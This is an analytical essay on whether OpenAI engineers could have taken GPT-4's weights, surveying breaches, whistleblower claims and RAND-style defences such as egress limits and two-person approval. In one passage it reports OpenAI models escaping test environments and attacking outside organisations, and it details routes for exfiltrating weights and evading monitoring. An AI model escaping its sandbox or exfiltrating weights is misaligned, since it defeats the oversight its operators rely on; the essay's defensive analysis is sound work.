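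Knowing when OpenAI introduced its security controls would help in assessing Saunders's testimony. If OpenAI showed that two people had to approve every request to read GPT-4's weights from the day training ended, and that no unprotected copies existed, Saunders would need to explain his claim. His account would look considerably stronger if the rule began in March 2024, a few weeks after he left.

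He also predicted that OpenAI would not be ready in time for AGI. OpenAI's 2025 measures are relevant to this prediction because it is about how fast the company can improve.

### The case for saying nothing

OpenAI's best defense of its silence is that details of old flaws can help new attackers. Suppose the problem in 2023 was an automatic backup that ignored the permissions on the original files. OpenAI might have fixed it for GPT-4 while the same backup software still ran elsewhere in the company. An attacker who read about the old flaw would then know where to look. OpenAI had also withheld the details of its detection systems in June 2024, three months before the hearing, so this kind of secrecy was already its policy when Saunders testified.

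The claim was also hard to rebut. Saunders didn't specify a flaw or a month, so to deny the claim honestly, OpenAI would have had to establish that over three years, no place where it kept a copy of its best models had been open to hundreds of engineers for a long period. Few companies keep records good enough for that. A company may be unable to rule out a claim without knowing that it is true, and its lawyers would probably advise it to keep quiet in either case.

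OpenAI's silence is not an admission, and it is evidence that Saunders was right only if somebody asked the company about his claim. There is no sign that any reporter or senator did. OpenAI did answer other critics in 2024. It publicly disagreed with many of the claims of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee who had criticised its security, and it rejected the charge that it had rushed the tests of GPT-4o. Had it been asked about Saunders's claim, it might have been expected to contradict him too if it could do so easily.

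Despite the need for secrecy, OpenAI could have said that it had investigated the claim and disagreed with it, or that it had fixed the flaws by a certain date. Neither statement would have told an attacker anything useful. It could also have given the senators the details in private, and it may have done so.

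## Does other evidence support the claim?

Several people who worked at OpenAI, and some who broke into its systems, have criticised the company's security. Their accounts make Saunders's claim more believable, but none independently confirms that an engineer could have taken GPT-4's weights.

To confirm the claim, a report would have to be about insiders, since Saunders spoke of OpenAI's own engineers. It would also have to cover model weights, not only code, messages or research notes, and describe the company between August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and February 2024, when Saunders resigned. A report that meets only some of these conditions is still some evidence for the claim, because a company that is careless with its code may well be careless with its weights.

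### The hacker in the staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their latest work. Two people who described the breach to the *New York Times*, in the article that The Star carried, said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. They decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government.

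The timing of the breach fits Saunders's claim, but the thief was an outsider who took conversations from a staff forum. The breach may even count slightly in OpenAI's favour, since it suggests that something separated the forum from the models. That evidence is weak because neither source is reported to have said whether the hacker tried to reach the models. Saunders's claim was also about what engineers could reach, and someone who can read a forum doesn't necessarily control an engineer's account.

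The public learned of the breach about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people talked to a newspaper. OpenAI could evidently keep a security incident quiet, so the lack of any public report that someone stole GPT-4's weights is weak evidence that nobody did.

### Complaints from Saunders's own team

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent OpenAI's board a memo in which he argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that the memo covered the theft of both model weights and "algorithmic secrets", meaning the methods a company uses to build its models.

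The memo comes closer to Saunders's claim than any other known document. It concerned the same files, and Aschenbrenner almost certainly wrote it while Saunders worked at OpenAI. He was thinking of foreign spies, but a spy agency can get at a company's files by recruiting an employee or planting one. According to The Star, he said OpenAI's defences would not protect its key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company.

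OpenAI has not published the memo, so outsiders can't tell how well it supports Saunders's claim. If Aschenbrenner wrote that every researcher could open the folder with GPT-4's weights, the memo would be the independent confirmation Saunders lacks. But he may have written only that OpenAI could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. That was true of nearly every technology company in 2023, and it would be little evidence of what an ordinary engineer could do.

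OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but he argued that the real motive was political. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". In a longer version of the statement, in Cyber Daily's *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (2024), OpenAI also disputed his "characterisations of our security" and said it had dealt with the forum breach and told the board about it before he joined.

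OpenAI's claim that the forum breach came before Aschenbrenner arrived is hard to reconcile with his account. He said on the podcast that a major security incident happened a few weeks after he first circulated the memo, and that this prompted him to send it to board members. Either he meant a different incident, or he or OpenAI has the order wrong. A second incident would be important, but neither has described one.

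By the time Aschenbrenner spoke in public, OpenAI had fired him, which gave him a grievance against the company. He wrote the memo before he was fired, and complaining to the board was risky for an employee. The memo would therefore be better evidence than the interview, if anyone ever releases it. The reason for his dismissal matters less, because even if OpenAI fired him for complaining, that wouldn't show that the complaint was correct.

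At the hearing, Blumenthal read out one of a series of posts that Jan Leike published on X on 17 May 2024 to explain why he left OpenAI. In the series, Leike listed the work he thought the company was neglecting: security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick), superalignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

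Two of Leike's eight subjects, security and confidentiality, relate to theft, but he did not mention weights, staff access or any particular flaw. His posts support the view that OpenAI spent too little on security while Saunders was there, and as a manager he would have known how the company divided its resources. He joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, later that month, which is a reason for some caution, though he had little to gain from including confidentiality, the seventh subject on his list.

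Saunders, Leike and Aschenbrenner all worked on the Superalignment team. They may have noticed the same weaknesses separately, or one may have told the others about them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had come from the team that ran OpenAI's storage systems.

### What five people told Reuters

In early November 2026, Reuters published the fullest account so far of who could see what inside OpenAI, and AsiaOne carried the story. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff raised security concerns even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that complaints about internal vulnerabilities continued for years.

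Employees told OpenAI's top leaders and its board that the company's controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to get sensitive information about its technology relatively easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

No senator asked Helen Toner about this at the 2024 hearing. Reuters did not report which directors heard the complaints, when, or whether anyone mentioned weights.

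The sources' main example was OpenAI's monorepo, a single store that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. An engineer fixing the billing page, for example, might also have been able to read how a research team trained its next model.

Broad access to code is a common side effect of monorepos. OpenAI keeps its monorepo on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository and do not stop a user from reading particular folders inside it. A company that wants to hide one project from most of its engineers has to move that project out of the monorepo.

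OpenAI's monorepo was so large and complicated that it may have put off some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a messaging service. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of the sources also said that researchers changed the internal tools they used to test AI systems, and that those changes did not always go through regular security reviews. OpenAI said it now reviews the tools periodically.

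This is the part of the Reuters story that best fits Saunders's word "vulnerabilities". For example, a researcher in a hurry to compare two checkpoints might edit a testing tool so that it can open the files without permission. If the change stayed in place, everyone who used the tool would have the same shortcut, and without a review nobody in security would know it existed. None of the sources described such a case, and some testing tools only send text to a model without accessing its weights.

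Saunders's reference to "hundreds of other engineers" also fits the other evidence. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so hundreds of engineers would have been a large share of the people who wrote code there. A flaw that so many people could exploit probably came from shared permissions or shared tools, the kind of weakness Reuters's sources described.

The dates fit the claim less well. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, about three months after GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI therefore already had GPT-4 on its machines if a complaint was made in October 2022, but not if it was made in 2021. Reuters did not date the complaints or say when researchers were changing tools without review. Since the complaints continued for years, some probably fall within Saunders's last 18 months at OpenAI, but nobody has shown that they concerned the flaws he had in mind.

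### OpenAI's answer about the monorepo

Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, cybercriminals and foreign states. She said the company's recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or all of its code.

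The statement about weights is almost certainly true. Code repositories are meant for small text files, and GitHub refuses ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes. A hypothetical 2-terabyte model would have to be split into at least 20,000 files to fit that limit. Companies keep weights in bulk storage instead, and it would be strange if OpenAI didn't.

For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence against Saunders's claim. He said that engineers could get past the access controls that protected OpenAI's models, wherever the company stored them, and he never said that the weights were in the monorepo.

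Someone with access to the code might have been able to use it to reach the weights. Code often contains the addresses of storage systems and the programs that load files from them, and occasionally a password that someone forgot to remove. If OpenAI's monorepo had held a working password for the storage that contained GPT-4, everyone who could read the code could also have read the model. Reuters's sources did not allege this, but OpenAI's reply does not rule it out. The company was also describing its arrangements in November 2026, more than two and a half years after Saunders left.

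OpenAI had reasons for giving its staff so much access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) notes Reuters's point that relatively open research practices help AI companies recruit people and encourage creative work. Researchers who can read each other's code find mistakes and reuse good ideas. Reuters's sources acknowledged that extra controls take engineering time and slow the work. OpenAI's leaders may have understood the risk and decided it was worth taking.

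Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", because moving fast matters more to them than being secure, even against the country's greatest adversaries. In 2024 Saunders had also blamed OpenAI's wish to maintain "research velocity". DePue was writing about AI leaders in general, and he did not say that he had seen anyone gain access to weights.

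### Warnings and break-ins in 2026

The *New York Times* published another critical report on 29 September 2026, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of it. Two employees had e-mailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

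Some of OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. The employees had therefore been right to worry about what a model might do during a test, but Saunders described a different danger, that an engineer could steal a model.

This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI put speed before security, because the reporters saw the messages themselves and didn't have to rely on the memory of an unhappy former employee. But it concerns decisions that executives made in 2026, when they may have been under more or less pressure than in 2023.

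OpenAI replied to the *New York Times* in general terms, saying it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to the AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

The newspaper also spoke to independent security researchers who had found flaws in OpenAI's systems in recent months. Some flaws let them view employees' internal communications, and others would have let them see the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings.

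In July 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the monorepo in less than 72 hours, starting from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum. That forum is a public website, not the staff forum that the hacker entered in 2023. The researchers submitted one harmless change to the code as proof, but did not read the source code or test how much further they could go. According to Plumb, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it.

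Hacktron's result supports part of what Reuters's sources said, because one employee's account was enough to get into the store that held most of OpenAI's code. It is also a real example of an outsider getting in through an honest insider's account.

But the researchers did not reach any weights or claim that they could have. They wrote that what they could "theoretically access" was huge, and gave GitHub, Slack and e-mail as examples. They also used versions of Anthropic's Claude models that did not exist when Saunders was at OpenAI. The attack took three days in 2026, but in 2023 it might have taken the same people months, or failed.

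Hacktron sells security services, so it benefits from publicity about breaking into a famous company. It is unlikely to have made up the break-in, since OpenAI confirmed the fix. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) reports that on 6 November OpenAI announced it would work with Hacktron to test OpenAI's connections to outside services. Hacktron now has a business reason to be polite about OpenAI, but it published its findings before that announcement.

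### A quarter of the engineers

OpenAI reorganised its security work in the summer of 2026. Two of Reuters's sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of securing its internal systems. One of them said that Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to the task in August.

OpenAI has given a similar figure. EconoTimes reports the company as saying that 25% of its product engineers took part in a "security sprint", a short period in which staff concentrate on finding and fixing weaknesses. "Reassigned" sounds like a lasting change of job, while a sprint may be over in weeks. Either way, OpenAI took many people off other work. On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was planning another sprint with researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, who would use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses.

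This was a much larger effort than anything OpenAI is known to have made in 2024 or 2025. The most likely causes are the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked other organisations and Hacktron reached its code. Neither is much evidence about how secure GPT-4's weights were three years earlier. But the size of the effort suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought there was a lot to fix, which is more likely if the company had put off security work for years.

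### The recording device

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has tested the allegations in the complaint, and he is presumed innocent.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) describes the allegations against Alfozan. Prosecutors say that on about 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder with encrypted contents, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. According to the complaint, security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to enter it, and on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. Prosecutors also allege that he had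 used an internal tool to ask where OpenAI's leaders held their meetings. His lawyer said the allegations seemed "wholly out of character for him".

Reuters added that, according to a court filing, Alfozan had used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, his home country. It also reported that a member of the Saudi royal family he often communicated with had tried to hire him for an AI startup there. In announcing the charge, the Justice Department did not allege that any government was involved.

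Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Alfozan held without bail in October because he might flee. On 24 November the same judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that his lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete.

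In early December, federal prosecutors asked a judge to send the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he was obeying the conditions of his release and was not a flight risk.

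The Alfozan case concerns an insider, but OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He joined the company in July 2025, 17 months after Saunders left, so his case can't show what engineers could copy in 2023.

Even if prosecutors prove everything in the complaint, they will have shown only that one employee was willing to spy on OpenAI. That would help in judging how dangerous it is to give hundreds of people an opportunity to steal, but it wouldn't show that the opportunity existed. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that some researchers have concluded from the allegations that AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can access.

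### How far the evidence goes

| Evidence | Does it concern insiders? | Does it concern weights? | Does it fall between August 2022 and February 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the staff forum | No, an outside hacker | Reportedly not | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner's memo | Partly: spies who might infiltrate the company | Yes, by his account | Almost certainly |
| Leike's posts | He did not say | He did not say | Probably in part |
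| Reuters investigation | Yes | No | Probably in part |
| Staff e-mails to executives | No, they were about monitoring models in tests | Not clearly | No |
| Hacktron's break-in | Only through an employee's account | No | No |
| Recording-device case | Yes, if the allegations are true | No | No |

No row has a clear yes in all three columns. Aschenbrenner's memo comes closest, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI has read it.

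The evidence for a broader pattern is much better. Five people told Reuters that staff could see far more than their jobs required, and Hacktron showed that one employee's account gave access to the main code repository. Leike, DePue, Reuters's sources and the e-mails seen by the *New York Times* all suggest that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly chose speed over security. Saunders said the same about the company's motives in 2024, before most of this became public.

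How much should the pattern raise the probability of his specific claim? Suppose that 40% of AI companies with lax internal security leave their weights open to hundreds of engineers for months, and that 10% of careful companies do. A reader who thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have been lax or careful should put the chance of such a flaw at

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

Now suppose the reports of 2024 and 2026 convince the reader that OpenAI was 90% likely to have been lax. The chance rises to

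0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out Saunders's testimony, which should raise the result further. But they show why even strong evidence of a lax culture can't settle whether the claim is true. A company may let everyone read its code and still restrict access to its weights, because the weights are its most valuable files and are easier to keep in one place.

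The critics are also hard to count. Reuters did not name its five sources, and Saunders, Leike or Aschenbrenner could be among them. If so, some of the apparent agreement comes from counting the same person twice. The sources' jobs matter too, because an engineer who ran OpenAI's storage would know who could access the weights, while someone in another department might only have heard complaints.

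The sources can be reliable even though they are anonymous. The reporters presumably know who they are, and the employees who spoke to the *New York Times* did so without permission and could lose their jobs for it. People rarely take that risk over something they consider trivial, though they may still exaggerate.

The news organisations and OpenAI have their own interests. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in its 2024 article about the forum breach. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at what it emphasises, but it would be reckless for the newspaper to misdescribe e-mails that OpenAI also has while suing the company. Reuters noted that OpenAI was planning a very large sale of shares to the public, so OpenAI's spokespeople had a strong reason to reassure investors and a legal reason not to say anything plainly false.

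There is little direct evidence against Saunders. The controls OpenAI described in June 2024 would count against him if they were in place in earlier years, but the company gave no dates. The 2023 hacker reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models, and OpenAI says the monorepo contains no weights. Both statements could be true even if hundreds of engineers could open GPT-4's files by another route.

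## How do engineers get past access controls, and what would stop them?

Saunders did not name the flaws that he said would have let engineers steal GPT-4, and OpenAI has not described them. Insiders tend to get past access controls by exploiting a few familiar weaknesses, each with a known remedy. OpenAI could have had any of them, but no public evidence shows which it had.

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 methods of stealing weights, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. Experts disagreed about many of the methods but generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. According to the report, strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for gaps elsewhere.

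### Permissions wider than the job

Suppose Dana, the invented engineer from the earlier example, spends two weeks helping to evaluate a new model and gets permission to read its checkpoints. Dana then moves to the billing team, and nobody withdraws the permission. After a few more moves like this, Dana can open four teams' files. Companies also tend to give permissions to whole groups to save time. If an administrator gives "all of research" access to a folder to get one experiment running, several hundred people can open it.

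The remedy is *least privilege*, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its task needs. In the most basic version RAND described, a company sorts its staff into a few roles, such as engineering and human resources, which still gives every engineer the same access. It is better for the security team to track who can reach what and remove permissions that nobody needs any more. It is better still for permissions to expire unless someone renews them. If everyone forgets to renew Dana's access to the checkpoints, she loses it and at worst has to ask for it again.

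Someone who uses a leftover permission isn't, strictly speaking, bypassing access controls, because the software still authorizes them. Saunders spoke of engineers bypassing controls, so leftover permissions alone don't fully match his description. Least privilege also can't stop a thief whose current job requires the access.

### Code that runs beside the weights

A researcher whose programs can read the weights can usually copy them too. The remedy is a hardened interface, software that sits between the researcher and the files, runs the requested calculation and returns only the result. RAND described three ways to build one.

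The company can restrict which functions people run on the model. Someone who only needs answers sends text and gets text back. Someone who fine-tunes the model can send in lists of numbers and receive the outputs and corrections that training requires, while the weights stay where they are. The security team has to review each permitted function, which is hard because one that looks harmless may leak the weights if an engineer can call it often enough or choose what it calculates.

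Alternatively, the company can let people run any code but limit how much data comes out. RAND's example was a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Even if the hypothetical 2-terabyte model were rounded to 4 bits and cut to a quarter, leaving 125 gigabytes, copying it out at that rate would take about 36 years.

Work that needs the most flexibility can be done in a sealed room. Engineers there can run and see anything, but the computers have no network connection or working ports, and guards stop anyone from bringing storage devices in or out. A thief could leave only with what they remembered or wrote on paper. Such rooms are expensive, and it is hard to build enough of them for a large research staff.

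RAND also suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code under an output limit, 50 work in the sealed room, and 20 copy the weights. Saunders's "hundreds" is at least ten times the number who could copy the weights under that proposal.

### One person who can change the rules

An engineer who can't open a folder may be able to edit the software that controls access to it. Administrators often can, because someone has to fix that software when it breaks. Even if a company applied least privilege perfectly to the weights, anyone who can edit that software could still reach them.

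Two-person authorisation stops an engineer from getting past access controls alone if it covers changes to the access rules as well as requests for the files. RAND recommended that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code, and stressed that the system must have no override that lets one person push a change through. It also recommended that any full copy of the weights require several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of security, and that the number of copies be fixed in advance.

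Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person pays attention. If a tired colleague approves forty requests a day without reading them, a thief can get a request approved without an accomplice. An outsider who has taken over two employees' accounts can also propose a change from one and approve it from the other while both owners are asleep. RAND therefore suggested that companies facing serious spies wait at least 24 hours before such a change takes effect, so that other people can see it and object.

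### Copies without a list, access without a record

A company can only protect the copies of a model's weights that it knows about. Researchers copy weights to a faster server, evaluators keep an old checkpoint for comparison, and backup software copies both. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common.

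The remedy is a central inventory that records where every copy is and who is responsible for it. A company also needs to search its network for copies, because the inventory won't include any that were forgotten. RAND's looser standard allows untracked copies if the company regularly searches for them and applies the same rules to each one. Its stricter standard requires the company to keep the weights in a few central places and prevent researchers from making more copies.

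A log of who opened the weights is useful only if those people can't change it. An engineer with full control of a server may be able to delete a log stored on it. Logs should therefore go to a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits. In RAND's stricter version, they travel there over a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

Logging may deter theft if staff know about it, and it gives the security team a chance to notice a theft in progress if somebody reads the logs, but it can't stop one. RAND recommended that people check a sample of the logs by hand while software looks for oddities such as unusually large transfers. It also mentioned honeypots, fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when someone opens them, but many experts believe these don't work.

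### Why "hundreds" matters

The number of people who can reach the weights affects the risk even if all of them seem trustworthy. Suppose that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning thief in a given year, and that each decides independently of the others. Both assumptions are invented. With 300 people, the chance of at least one thief is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

With 10 people it is about 1%. The company has made itself far safer without making anyone more honest.

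Two-person authorisation helps too, because a lone thief then needs an accomplice. The chance that the 300 people include at least two thieves is about 1 in 27, and with 10 people it is about 1 in 22,000. The two thieves would also have to find each other, and a thief who approaches the wrong colleague is likely to be reported.

But people don't decide independently whether to steal. A round of layoffs can embitter many employees at once, and a foreign intelligence service can approach dozens of them in one campaign. Suppose instead that nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth year each of the 300 has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a thief. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of at least one thief in a given year drops to about 9.5%, but the chance of at least two more than doubles, to about 8%. Two-person authorisation is still worth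 having, but it helps much less when everyone is tempted at the same time.

A recruiter can also trick engineers who are unwilling to betray their employer. RAND pointed out that spies can lie about who they are and adapt the story to the listener. They might tell an engineer who thinks the company is too secretive that the files will go to a group that campaigns for openness.

Outsiders can also target any account, however honest its owner. If each account had a 1 in 200 chance of being broken into each year (another invented figure), the chance of losing at least one in a year would be about 78% with 300 accounts and 5% with 10. An attacker needs only one account and can look for the most careless owner. In 2026, Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's main code store through a single employee's account.

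### The engineer who copied Google's files

Nobody knows how likely an engineer at an AI company is to steal, but such thefts do happen. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

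Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the trade-secret verdicts stand. Each of those counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

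Ding's lawyer argued at trial that his client never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Even if that is true, a company whose model weights are copied to someone's private computer has to depend on that person's restraint and on the security of their home.

The case concerned trade-secret files about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, rather than a frontier model's weights. The Justice Department said Ding "abused his privileged access", so he seems to have misused permissions Google gave him, whereas Saunders spoke of people getting past controls. The case shows that an engineer at a leading AI company was willing to steal and could keep uploading copies for almost a year. Google still employed him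 eight months after the last of those uploads, so it had probably not noticed them.

Documents like these are harder to guard than weights. According to a later RAND report, algorithmic insights (the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models) are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, while a company can gather its weights in one place.

### How long would the files take to leave?

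Weights are also easier to guard because they are so large. An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections, however clever the attack.

The invented model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the files would leave in

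16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

A thief could finish the transfer in an afternoon. If the company limited the connection to 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, the same transfer would take about 185 days, or less if the thief shrank the files first.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
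| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |

The last row matters only if a quarter of the weights would be useful, which depends on the model's design. These times are for a thief who can use the whole connection.

A limit of 1 megabit per second is loose by RAND's standards. For companies that need protection from foreign intelligence services, RAND suggested limiting outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, enforced by hardware such as cables that can't carry more. For the invented model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief could still take the 125-gigabyte version in 15 months. With the tenfold safety margin that RAND advised, the limit falls to 10 gigabytes a year, and the same theft takes more than 12 years.

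Limiting transfer speeds so that a theft takes 185 days gives the security team half a year to catch the thief, but the thief still gets the weights if nobody is monitoring transfers. Saunders said the vulnerabilities lasted for "long periods of time", so a patient engineer might have had months to copy the weights.

#### Customers need bandwidth too

Research machines can work under tight limits on outgoing data more easily than the machines that answer the public. A chatbot that sent 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each would send 200 gigabytes a day, so a connection with enough capacity for those answers could also carry the 125-gigabyte version of the model in 15 hours. RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits, which some thought were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

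Researchers have since looked for ways to tighten the limits without cutting off customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that a company compress its answers before they leave, so it can set a lower limit and still serve the same customers. This helps because ordinary language compresses very well and model weights generally do not. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The strong model would send the weaker one only a few bits of help at a time, and the weaker one would write the full answer.

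*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) starts from a related advantage, that the traffic from a language model should be almost entirely predictable text. Its method is meant for cases where an attacker controls the server that runs the model. It excludes uploading the weights through a developer's laptop or carrying off the device that holds them, which are among the routes an engineer would be most likely to think of.

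*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences, and says companies could also limit transfers between their own machines. Internal limits would help against an insider, who may first need to move the weights from a guarded server to one with a less restricted connection.

#### What an egress limit can't stop

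A thief could avoid the limit by copying the files to a portable drive and walking out with it. At 200 megabytes a second, copying the full 2 terabytes would take less than three hours. RAND's stricter measures therefore include removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and banning phones and memory sticks near the machines. Most engineers who work on a model never enter the data centre where it runs, so a thief among them would usually have to get the files onto a local computer first, unless a laptop already held a copy.

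Small files also get through. Even at a full megabyte per page, Ding's 2,000 pages would have totaled only 2 gigabytes, which would have taken about 4.4 hours to send over the 1-megabit-per-second connection.

### Five security levels

RAND grouped these measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

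| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access by role; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate, opportunistic attempts | Logs that nobody can edit; weights kept on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces; few people with access; approval by two or more people |
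| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits built into the hardware; closer checks on staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network; nobody works alone with the system |

RAND warned that a company at SL2 has no defence designed for insiders, although they are one of its biggest risks. SL3 is the first level to cover them. It groups disgruntled employees with well-known criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ. A company at SL3 should also hire skilled outsiders to attack it, and give them an employee's login so they can test what an insider could do.

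If Saunders was right, OpenAI was below SL3 during the periods he described, because hundreds of insiders could have defeated its defences. RAND published the full report in 2024, after he had left, so OpenAI could not have used it as a checklist while he was there. The report also had no legal force, and RAND described the levels as a rough guide rather than a standard.

Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

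The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 security possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The acknowledgments include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, though that does not mean he endorses the whole draft.

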